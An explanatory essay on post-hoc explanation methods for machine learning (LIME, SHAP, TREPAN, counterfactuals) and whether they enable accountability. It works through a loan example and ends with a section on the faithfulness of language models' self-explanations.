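# Post-hoc explanation methods for machine learning and whether they suffice for accountability

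## What post-hoc explanations are and what accountability asks of them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's decision that a separate procedure produces after the model has decided. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models to score loan applicants, estimate medical risks and predict reoffending. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow, so explainable AI researchers have built methods that describe a decision in terms people can understand, usually as a short list of the factors that counted most. Some laws now require explanations of certain automated decisions. People often want post-hoc explanations so that they can hold the bank, hospital or court to account, but researchers disagree about whether the explanations make this possible.

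### Models and black boxes

A trained model is a function from inputs to an output. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a credit model as its running example. The model takes an applicant's income, employment, existing debt and credit history and returns the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the applicant will fail to repay. A training algorithm fits this function to the records of past borrowers. The bank then picks a threshold, say 0.6, and refuses everyone who scores above it. A refusal therefore depends on both the fitted function and the bank's threshold, and an explanation of the score does not explain why the bank chose that threshold.

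The learned function captures correlation. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It might learn to label anything orange a basketball and still do well on other pictures from the same collection. A credit model can likewise be accurate by relying on something that happened to coincide with default among past borrowers but has no bearing on whether this applicant can repay.

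A model is a black box when people cannot follow its workings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says this happens either because the function is too complicated to comprehend, as with deep neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A court could order a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosing a neural network does little to help people understand it. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one can always print every weight and activation, but that nobody can understand the printout for all but trivial problems.

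An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation that produces its output. Under Lipton's strict version, a person should be able to work through every step in reasonable time, given the inputs and the model's parameters. Rudin reproduces a model of this sort that scores the risk of reoffending after release from prison, using five rules that add or subtract points. For instance, two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. Totals range from −1 to 4, corresponding to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%. An algorithm chose the points, but anyone can add them up on paper. A model's type doesn't guarantee that it is interpretable, since a linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

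An interpretable model's calculation is its explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a separate object built to describe a model after it has produced its output. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are often unnecessary. On structured records with meaningful entries, simple models tend to do about as well as complex ones. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes matches COMPAS in accuracy. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it, and interpretable models performed just as well. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also favour simple models, but object that the approach does not extend to images, text or large medical records, where a simple model of equal accuracy may not exist. Even if they are right, Rudin's evidence suggests that for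 loans, using a black box is often a choice, and a bank might have to justify that choice as well as the refusal.

Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the behaviour of the whole model. Tajouri and colleagues invent an applicant who earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice recently. A local explanation of her score of 0.8 starts from an average score of 0.4, adds 0.3 for the defaults and 0.2 for the low income, and subtracts 0.1 for the job. A global explanation gives the average size of such contributions over many applicants, which in their example is 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for the job. The applicant mostly needs the local explanation, but a regulator who suspects that the bank disadvantages an entire district would learn little from one person's figures.

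### Accountability as a relation

In ordinary political talk, "accountability" means something like good conduct, which is too vague to test anything against. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, proposed a narrower sense in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), writing about the institutions of the European Union. He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

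The definition requires the actor to be under an obligation, formal or informal, so a company that publishes whatever it likes is not rendering account. The account must also go to a particular forum, so publishing to the world at large does not count. Bovens says transparency is not enough, since information can be public without anyone in particular scrutinising it. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from just handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, may still be very effective in getting a wrong put right.

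Bovens was not thinking about algorithms, so applying this to a refused loan takes some care. The actor is the bank, because a model can suffer no consequences and holding it accountable would let the bank avoid responsibility. It may still be hard to identify who within or outside the bank is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One firm may have trained the model, another supplied the credit records, and a manager set the threshold. Courts commonly deal with this by holding the organisation responsible as a whole. The forum might be a court, a regulator, an ombudsman or the applicant herself, and each will want different information and apply different criteria. The applicant is the weakest of these. Bovens doubts that agencies answering directly to clients and citizens always amounts to full accountability, since the clients often have no power to judge or sanction.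 An applicant who receives an explanation and can do nothing with it is in that position, unless a body with those powers supports her.

An explanation, then, does not amount to accountability by itself. A forum uses it to hold someone to account, so the useful question is whether it is fit for that purpose.

### Four tests

The forum needs an account of what really happened. To question the actor, it needs some means of verifying the account and something definite to dispute. To pass judgement, it needs a standard. That gives four tests for any explanation of an automated decision:

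- Is the explanation faithful?
- Can someone other than its provider check it?
- Does it show a specific point to contest?
- Does it justify the decision under a stated standard, and not only describe its cause?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision. If a bank's model rejected an applicant because of her postcode but the bank's letter cites her income, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the explanations that looked more convincing, but they would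 learn nothing about how the model works.

Matching the model's outputs is not sufficient either. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, but the explanation "the model flagged this man because he is black" would be false, because race is not one of the model's inputs.

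Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it cannot be perfectly faithful to the model. Rudin sees this as a reason for distrust, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody can tell which. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose. This is reasonable for an engineer, who can accept a known error rate. But an applicant needs to understand one decision, and she cannot tell from an average whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn advocates of "inherently interpretable" models that someone has to verify that a model is interpretable. Researchers once considered this true of attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words more heavily than others.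 Later work cast doubt on it.

Independent checking matters because reading an explanation does not reveal whether it is faithful. Sheh and Monteath observe that indefinitely many explanations fit any one decision but only one matches the process behind it, and the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is that one. They think this is harmless when a service robot has to make its behaviour understandable to the people around it, but unacceptable when investigators look into a failure or a breach of the rules. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The checker therefore needs something besides the text. An applicant who has only the bank's letter cannot test what it tells her, but a regulator can do so by rerunning the bank's model on her file with the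 postcode changed.

Contestability is an affected person's ability to dispute a specific step or fact behind a decision and have it reviewed. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish it from explainability by purpose, since explanations are meant to increase understanding, whereas contestability lets people challenge a decision and appeal. An applicant who learns that the bank counted a missed payment in March can produce a bank statement showing that she paid, while one who hears only that her "overall risk profile" was too high has nothing to disprove. Even useful advice may not help an applicant challenge a decision. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that another 100 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan. They rate this as more useful than a bare list of causes, which is true if she can earn more, but it treats the refusal as settled. Alfrink et al.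 want contestable systems to be open to human intervention not only on appeal but also during design and development, when people make choices such as where to set the threshold.

A justification gives reasons to accept a decision, whereas an explanation may only describe how the decision came about. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking more balanced, and the move happens to be the best one available. The player's reason explains the move but does not justify it. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her cannot tell whether a ratio at that level warrants a refusal. If the bank adds that its credit policy, under a national lending rule, bars loans above a ratio of 45%, she can check the refusal against that standard and can also challenge the standard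 itself. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

Robbins concludes from this that machine learning is unnecessary wherever its explanations can be judged. To judge an explanation, someone must already know which considerations are acceptable for that decision, and a bank that has such a list could program it directly. Babic and colleagues reply that one can know the acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to look only at college grades and an entrance test, and still need data to find the best combination of the two. The reply seems right, but much of Robbins's argument stands, because the standard for judging an explanation still has to come from outside the model,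 and someone has to settle it beforehand.

Babic and colleagues also question whether faithfulness should be one of the tests. They use philosophy's distinction between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeals court, for example, reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not normally ask what motivated the judge. Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods are meant to give motivating reasons but fail to, so people should demand normative reasons instead, and can trust a reliable model whose use is justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works.

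Some decisions are wrong because of the reason they were made. Lipton notes that whether an employer rejected a candidate because of race affects whether the rejection was legal. If race was the reason, a good alternative reason supplied afterwards does not make the rejection legal. Babic and colleagues themselves accept that an appeals court would care about evidence of a bribe. They recommend looking at outcomes, and an auditor can detect some of these wrongs from outcomes alone, by noticing that refusals are concentrated in one group. But a pattern across thousands of applicants does not establish why one of them was refused, so a forum that hears individual complaints needs both a faithful account of how the decision was made and a justification for it.

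### Where an ontology comes in

If the standard must exist outside the model, one option is to write it in a form a computer can use. Aler Tubella et al. (2020) study what assurances people need when they contest a black box's decision, and propose combining rule-based methods with established software engineering. A related but more ambitious option is an ontology, a formal, machine-readable statement of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules that hold among them.

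An ontology and its rules can be used in a lending system in three ways. The first is to word the explanation of a decision. A black-box model refuses the loan, and a program then phrases the explanation in the ontology's terms, such as "default" or "secured debt". The second is to make the decision, with a program deriving the refusal by applying the lending rules to the applicant's file. The third is to check the decision, with a program testing the black-box model's proposed refusal against the rules before the bank acts on it.

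## How attribution, surrogate and counterfactual methods explain a decision

The best-known post-hoc methods all explain a single decision of a trained model, but they give different kinds of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the decision. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) illustrate both with a refused loan in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The bank might tell Mr Smith that his low income was relevant to the refusal (an attribution), or that he would have received the loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more (a counterfactual). Some methods use a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box.

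### The loan example

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's probability of default using only whether her income is low and whether she has been in her current job for a short time ("short tenure"). The lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability is 0.5 or above.

| Profile | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.1 | Approved |
| Low income only | 0.3 | Approved |
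| Short tenure only | 0.2 | Approved |
| Both features | 0.9 | Refused |

Our applicant has both features, so the lender refuses her. Low income on its own adds 0.2 to the score and short tenure on its own adds 0.1. If these effects simply added up, she would score 0.4 and get the loan. The other 0.5 of her score arises only when the features occur together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between income and tenure.

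This table is the entire model, so nobody would need a post-hoc method to understand it. Real credit models can have dozens or hundreds of inputs, too many for anyone to write out such a table. With a model this small, we can compare each method's explanation with what the model actually does.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe everywhere and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME doesn't need to look inside the model, only to send it inputs and read off the scores. It works as follows:

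1. Rewrite the case as a list of components that a person would recognise, each either present or absent. For a text these are words, for an image they are patches, and for our applicant they are low income and short tenure.
2. Create many variants of the case by switching off components at random, and have the model score each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
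4. Fit a simple model to these scores, usually a weighted sum of a few components, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's score for a variant, and $g(z')$ is the simple model's score for the same variant written as a list of components. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ depends on the variant's distance $D$ from the original case $x$ and on a width $\sigma$ that the user sets. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of components in the explanation at $K$.

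Our applicant has only four possible variants, including her actual profile. If all four get equal weight, the best-fitting sum is −0.025, plus 0.45 for low income, plus 0.35 for short tenure. The 0.45 is the average of what low income adds without short tenure (0.2) and with it (0.7), and the 0.35 is the average of what short tenure adds without low income (0.1) and with it (0.6). For the applicant, the surrogate gives −0.025 + 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.775, where the model gives 0.9. For someone with neither feature it gives −0.025, which is impossible for a probability. It misses every profile by 0.125, because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce an effect that depends on a combination. Even so, all four of its scores fall on the same side of 0.5 as the model's, so the lender could truthfully report that the surrogate reproduces every one of the model's decisions.

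Weighting profiles by distance improves the fit near the applicant's own profile. If her profile has weight 1, the profiles that differ from it in one feature 1/4, and the profile that differs in both 1/16, the best-fitting sum is −0.22, plus 0.6 for income, plus 0.5 for tenure, which gives her 0.88. If the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficients approach 0.7 and 0.6, the amounts by which her score would drop if only her income or only her tenure were different. The coefficient for income is larger than the one for tenure at every width $\sigma$, but it can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.7 depending on the width, and nothing in the lender's model determines which width is right.

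The provider also chooses the distance measure, the cap $K$, the number of variants and the components themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that components can be too coarse. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches will show why. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness in drawing variants because it gives distant ones little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sampling is not an issue with four variants, but 50 yes-or-no components have more than a quadrillion combinations, so two runs of LIME will draw different samples and may return different coefficients.

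LIME can still be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation pointed to a possible problem, which the developers could confirm by counting words in their own data. A loan applicant who receives a LIME explanation can't check it this way because they don't have the training data.

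### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature. To determine the right numbers, they used a result from cooperative game theory, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats the features as the participants and the score as the proceeds.

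Lundberg and Lee set three conditions. The base value and the features' numbers must add up exactly to the model's score, which they call local accuracy. A feature that is absent must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's number must not fall. They showed that only one set of numbers meets all three conditions, the Shapley values:

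$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The expression in square brackets is the change in the score when feature $i$ becomes known after those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In effect, we reveal the features one at a time, record how much the score changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and average over every order.

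We can reveal two features in only two orders. Suppose we compare our applicant with someone who has neither feature and scores 0.1. If we reveal income first, the score rises by 0.2 to 0.3, and tenure then raises it by 0.6 to 0.9. If we reveal tenure first, the score rises by 0.1 to 0.2, and income then raises it by 0.7 to 0.9. Income's Shapley value is the average of 0.2 and 0.7, which is 0.45, and tenure's is the average of 0.6 and 0.1, which is 0.35. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the two scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The equal-weight surrogate gives the same values, but only because there are just two features.

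Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values if a particular formula replaces LIME's weights, which they regard as heuristic. The new weights force the simple model to match the original model exactly at the reference profile and the actual case. For our applicant, this fixes the base at 0.1 and the total at 0.9, leaving 0.8 to divide between the two features. On their own, the features add 0.2 and 0.1. The fit splits the remaining 0.5 equally, which again gives 0.45 and 0.35.

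Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Sarpong and Commey (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026) consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software then samples subsets instead. For models made of many decision trees, which lenders often use, it can use a faster exact algorithm.

The theorem yields unique numbers only after someone has defined $v(S)$. The lender's model can't score an application with the income left blank, so treating income as "unknown" means substituting another value. *The Explanation Game* (2019) makes this choice explicit by defining attributions as numbers that sum to the difference between the model's output and a chosen reference value.

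### The choice of reference group

Now compare our applicant with a group of people instead of with one ideal borrower. In this group 90% have low income and 10% have short tenure, independently of each other. The group's average score is

0.09 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.335.

If we give everyone in the group the applicant's low income, the average becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. If we give everyone her short tenure instead, it becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Income therefore adds 0.025 when it comes first and 0.07 when it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.0475. Tenure adds 0.495 or 0.54, so its value is 0.5175. Tenure is now the main reason by a wide margin.

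The applicant and the model are the same as before. Against someone with neither feature, both of hers are unusual. Almost everyone in the group has a low income too, so her income does little to explain why she scores worse than they do. Other references produce other answers:

| Compared with | Reference score | Income | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither feature | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
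| An applicant with low income only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| An applicant with short tenure only | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A group with 90% low income, 10% short tenure | 0.335 | 0.0475 | 0.5175 |
| A group with 10% low income, 90% short tenure | 0.255 | 0.6075 | 0.0375 |

Every row is a correct calculation, and the numbers in each row add up to the gap between her score and the reference score. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1x_2$, where moving the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attribution from half for each feature to none for the first and all for the second. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which surveys ways to compute Shapley values, adds that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point. A black image can serve as a reference for images, but an applicant whose entries are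 all zero has no income, debts or job, and no lender would treat that person as typical. Software often draws the reference from a sample of past records, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different sample changes the quantity the software is estimating. More computing time does not remove this problem, because it is not random error.

American credit rules offer some guidance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs the reasons lenders give for refusals. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or furthest below all applicants. The regulators had simple points systems in mind, but both comparisons can also be used with Shapley values.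 In our example, the approved applicants closest to the threshold have low income but not short tenure, so compared with them, the refused applicant's entire gap is due to tenure. Compared with all applicants, the main reason is income if 90% of them have short tenure. A lender could therefore cite either tenure or income as the main reason for the same refusal and point to a comparison that the regulators suggest.

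This also happens with more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit-bureau records and examined an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the missed payments contributed most to the gap. When they compared her only with passing applicants who had similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, her revolving credit use contributed most. Both groups had passed, so a rule requiring comparison with approved applicants would not settle which factor ranks first.

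Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse a procedure of this kind proposed by a US bank. The procedure calculates each feature's Shapley contribution against approved reference profiles, averages the results, and lists a fixed number of features with the largest averages as the reasons for refusal. They find that the purpose of a refusal notice supports some of these choices and leaves others open. Comparing with approved applicants seems to me a sensible default for such notices, because a refused applicant presumably wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan. The bank would still have to say which approved applicants it used.

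The provider must also decide how to fill in the missing features when features are related. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual options. The interventional option draws missing values from the whole reference group, while the observational option draws them only from people who share the applicant's known features. Suppose half the group has both low income and short tenure and the other half has neither. The interventional values are 0.225 for income and 0.175 for tenure, but to calculate them the software must score people with only one of the features, and the group contains no such people. The observational values are 0.2 each, because in this group learning either feature reveals the other.

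The observational option avoids impossible combinations of features but can credit a feature that the model never uses. If the lender's model ignored tenure, tenure would still receive half the credit in this group because it accompanies low income. Rudin objects to explaining a prediction by race when race is not an input, and the same objection applies here. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values observationally, but several of their practical approximations assume that features are independent, which amounts to the interventional option. Some features also have to be changed together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and the percentage of credit used as one block, since changing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have.

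Even a well-chosen attribution explains only the score. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a feature's contribution to the score from the evidence it adds about default once the rest of the record is known. In their illustration, applicants with a certain record default 10% of the time, and learning about their revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%. The evidence revolving credit adds is the resulting increase in the odds of default, a factor of 2.25. A feature can account for much of an applicant's disadvantage in the score but add little evidence, because her missed payments already indicate the same financial trouble. An applicant who wants to argue that a factor counted too heavily needs to know how much evidence it added, which a SHAP value doesn't measure.

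Gradient methods, which are common for neural networks, measure how quickly the score changes as each input changes slightly. They need a smooth function, so suppose that income and tenure can take any values $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 and that the lender's score is 0.1 + 0.2$a$ + 0.1$b$ + 0.5$ab$, which matches the table at all four profiles. For the applicant, the gradient is 0.7 for income and 0.6 for tenure, the same values that LIME approaches with a very narrow neighbourhood. For someone with neither feature, it is 0.2 and 0.1. SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. Along a straight line, feature $i$ gets the value $(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$. If the reference is an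 applicant with neither feature, the values are 0.45 for income and 0.35 for tenure, as with SHAP. If the reference is an applicant with low income only, they are 0 and 0.6. The reference matters as much as before, and the provider also picks the path.

### TREPAN: one tree for the whole model

A global surrogate imitates the model for all cases at once. The classic method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed in the 1990s to turn a neural network into a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a decision. An ordinary tree algorithm learns from past records and runs short of them near the bottom of the tree, where few records remain to choose each question. TREPAN avoids this by inventing new records and having the network label them. It proceeds as follows:

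1. The network labels all the training records, and its predictions replace the true outcomes.
2. TREPAN picks the point in the tree where another question could help most. To find it, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each point by the share of those cases on which the tree disagrees with the network.
3. If too few records reach that point, it generates more by drawing each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the answers already given higher up. The network labels these as well.
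4. It looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates the labels, then tries to extend it into a test of the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold".
5. It stops at a point where nearly all cases have the same label, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree. For trees limited to 15 questions, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% on four data sets, which covered heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two problems in DNA analysis. The trees were also more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms had learned directly from the data. Fidelity was considerably lower when Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, used TREPAN to imitate a model of 200 decision trees that predicted changes in US unemployment from 134 economic indicators.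 Trees with at most 10 questions had a fidelity of 71% to 74%, so for more than a quarter of cases the surrogate would explain a prediction the model did not make.

In the loan example, TREPAN reproduces all four decisions with a single test of whether the applicant has both a low income and a short tenure. This test expresses the combination directly, whereas LIME and SHAP have to divide it between the features. But the tree omits the scores, so it does not show that the applicant was far above the threshold.

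A less flexible tree can look almost as good and mislead the applicant. Suppose the lender limits the tree to one question about one feature and trains it on the group with 90% low income and 10% short tenure. The best tree is "refuse if tenure is short". It is wrong only for people who have short tenure without low income, who make up 1% of the group, so its fidelity is 99%. Its explanation omits income, even though the model would have approved the applicant if her income had been higher. The lender's choices of tree size and test population produced both the high fidelity and the omission.

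Renard and colleagues point out that a surrogate may arbitrarily pick one of several correlated variables and leave out the rest, which gives a false impression of simplicity. They restrict each question in a surrogate tree to a group of related variables, defined by an expert or a correlation threshold. In their preliminary tests this did not clearly raise or lower fidelity, but they consider the trees easier to understand.

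### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed describing how a model's decision depends on facts about the person, without explaining the model's workings. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and would have approved the loan at £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

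To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered profile $x'$ that is as close as possible to the person's real profile $x$ and receives the desired score $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises profiles that miss the desired score and the second penalises distance from the real profile. The program raises $\lambda$, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough. This resembles training, except that the program holds the model fixed and adjusts the input. It can settle in different local minima depending on where it starts, and Wachter and colleagues suggest using these solutions as a set of alternative explanations.

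The loan example has two counterfactual explanations. If the applicant's income were not low, she would score 0.2, and if her tenure were not short, she would score 0.3. Both scores are below 0.5 and each requires changing only one feature, so "you would have been approved with a higher income" and "you would have been approved with longer tenure" are equally valid. An applicant who receives only one of them may reasonably but wrongly believe that it describes the only obstacle. Unlike the Shapley values, these explanations don't depend on a reference group, and the applicant could verify them if the lender let her submit altered applications.

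When the features are numbers, "closest" depends on how the provider measures distance. Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their college grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. One black student had a grade average of 2.4, an exam score of 28.5 and a well below average prediction. They asked what would have had to be different for the network to predict an average result. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 4.8 and an exam score of 29.4. Grade averages span a narrow range of numbers, so even an impossible jump counted as a small change. After they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the answer was 2.6 and 35.7. They recommend a third measure:

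$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how much the feature typically varies and is barely affected by extreme values. Minimizing this distance tends to change few features, so the explanation is short. For this student, the counterfactual kept the same grade average and raised the exam score to 35.8.

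All three answers also changed the student's race from black to white, which shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves a protected trait unchanged is no evidence that the trait was irrelevant. A lender that sends every applicant a counterfactual about income has therefore not shown that it ignores race.

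### What counterfactual advice takes for granted

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others constant. Wachter and colleagues admit that this treats the variables as independent, but defend it partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. That defence works for an applicant whose file contains the wrong salary, since correcting the entry changes nothing else about her, but not for an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Barocas and colleagues set out the assumptions the second applicant would be relying on.

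She would first have to assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something she can do. People change jobs or ask for a raise, and these actions can alter several features at once. A better-paid job raises income but resets tenure to zero. Waiting for a raise increases both, so the raise could be smaller than the explanation indicates. In the loan example, a new job with a high enough salary would still get the applicant approved, because short tenure alone scores only 0.2. But if the new salary fell slightly short, she would still score 0.9 and have to build up tenure again. If the lender had mentioned only income, she would have had no reason to expect this. How long a change takes also matters. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify by earning 5,000 dollars more or by staying in the job for another six months. If a raise takes six months of gruelling work, that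 person would do better to wait.

A second assumption is that the training data can be used to tell which of two changes is smaller. Barocas and colleagues describe one lender whose data equate a year in the job with 5,000 dollars of income and a competitor whose data equate it with 10,000 dollars. Suppose an applicant needs either 6,000 dollars more income or one more year in the job. On the first lender's scale the income change equals 1.2 years, so the lender recommends waiting. On the competitor's scale it equals 0.6 years, so the competitor recommends earning more. Neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for her, which would differ for someone with a new baby or a sick parent.

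Feature-based advice also doesn't account for the rest of a person's life. An explanation might encourage someone to stay in a job to build up tenure when another job offers much better health insurance. A higher income might also be worth pursuing for other reasons, even if the lender's calculation ranks it as the more distant option.

Finally, the advice rests on assumptions about the model that may not hold. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who has followed the advice may still be refused under the new model. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued for this reason that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must honour. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer in her job could harm her chances by staying too long. Lenders also set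 interest rates, so advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan is of little use to someone who wants only a cheap one.

Barocas and colleagues think the right features to mention depend on what the explanation is for. If it is meant as advice, the lender should mention whatever the applicant can change most easily. If it is meant to show what counted against her, the features she cannot change may be the most important, because they could reveal discrimination. A search for the easiest change will tend to leave those features out. The lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. It could instead send her many counterfactuals and let her choose. The loan example would need only two, but for a real model, a long enough list would reveal the model itself, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

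## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Attribution, surrogate and counterfactual methods all probe a model from outside. With a large language model, it is easier to ask the model to explain its own answer. Suppose a lender gives the model an applicant's file and asks whether to approve the loan and why. The model answers "refuse" and adds that the applicant's income is low and that she started her job only recently. These reasons are a self-explanation. They take almost no effort to produce, and because they come from the model that made the decision, readers can easily mistake them for a direct account of how it decided.

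The reasons a language model gives for its own answer are still a post-hoc explanation. The model writes by repeatedly calculating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. When it is asked about a loan application, one run of this calculation produces "refuse". Later runs produce the reasons, from a text that now contains the file, the question and the word "refuse". These runs can reuse some intermediate numbers from earlier ones, so some information about what led to the refusal may reach the explanation. This is not guaranteed, however, and a stock reason for refusing loans would continue the text just as well. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because the process that writes the explanation has no information about how the prediction came about.

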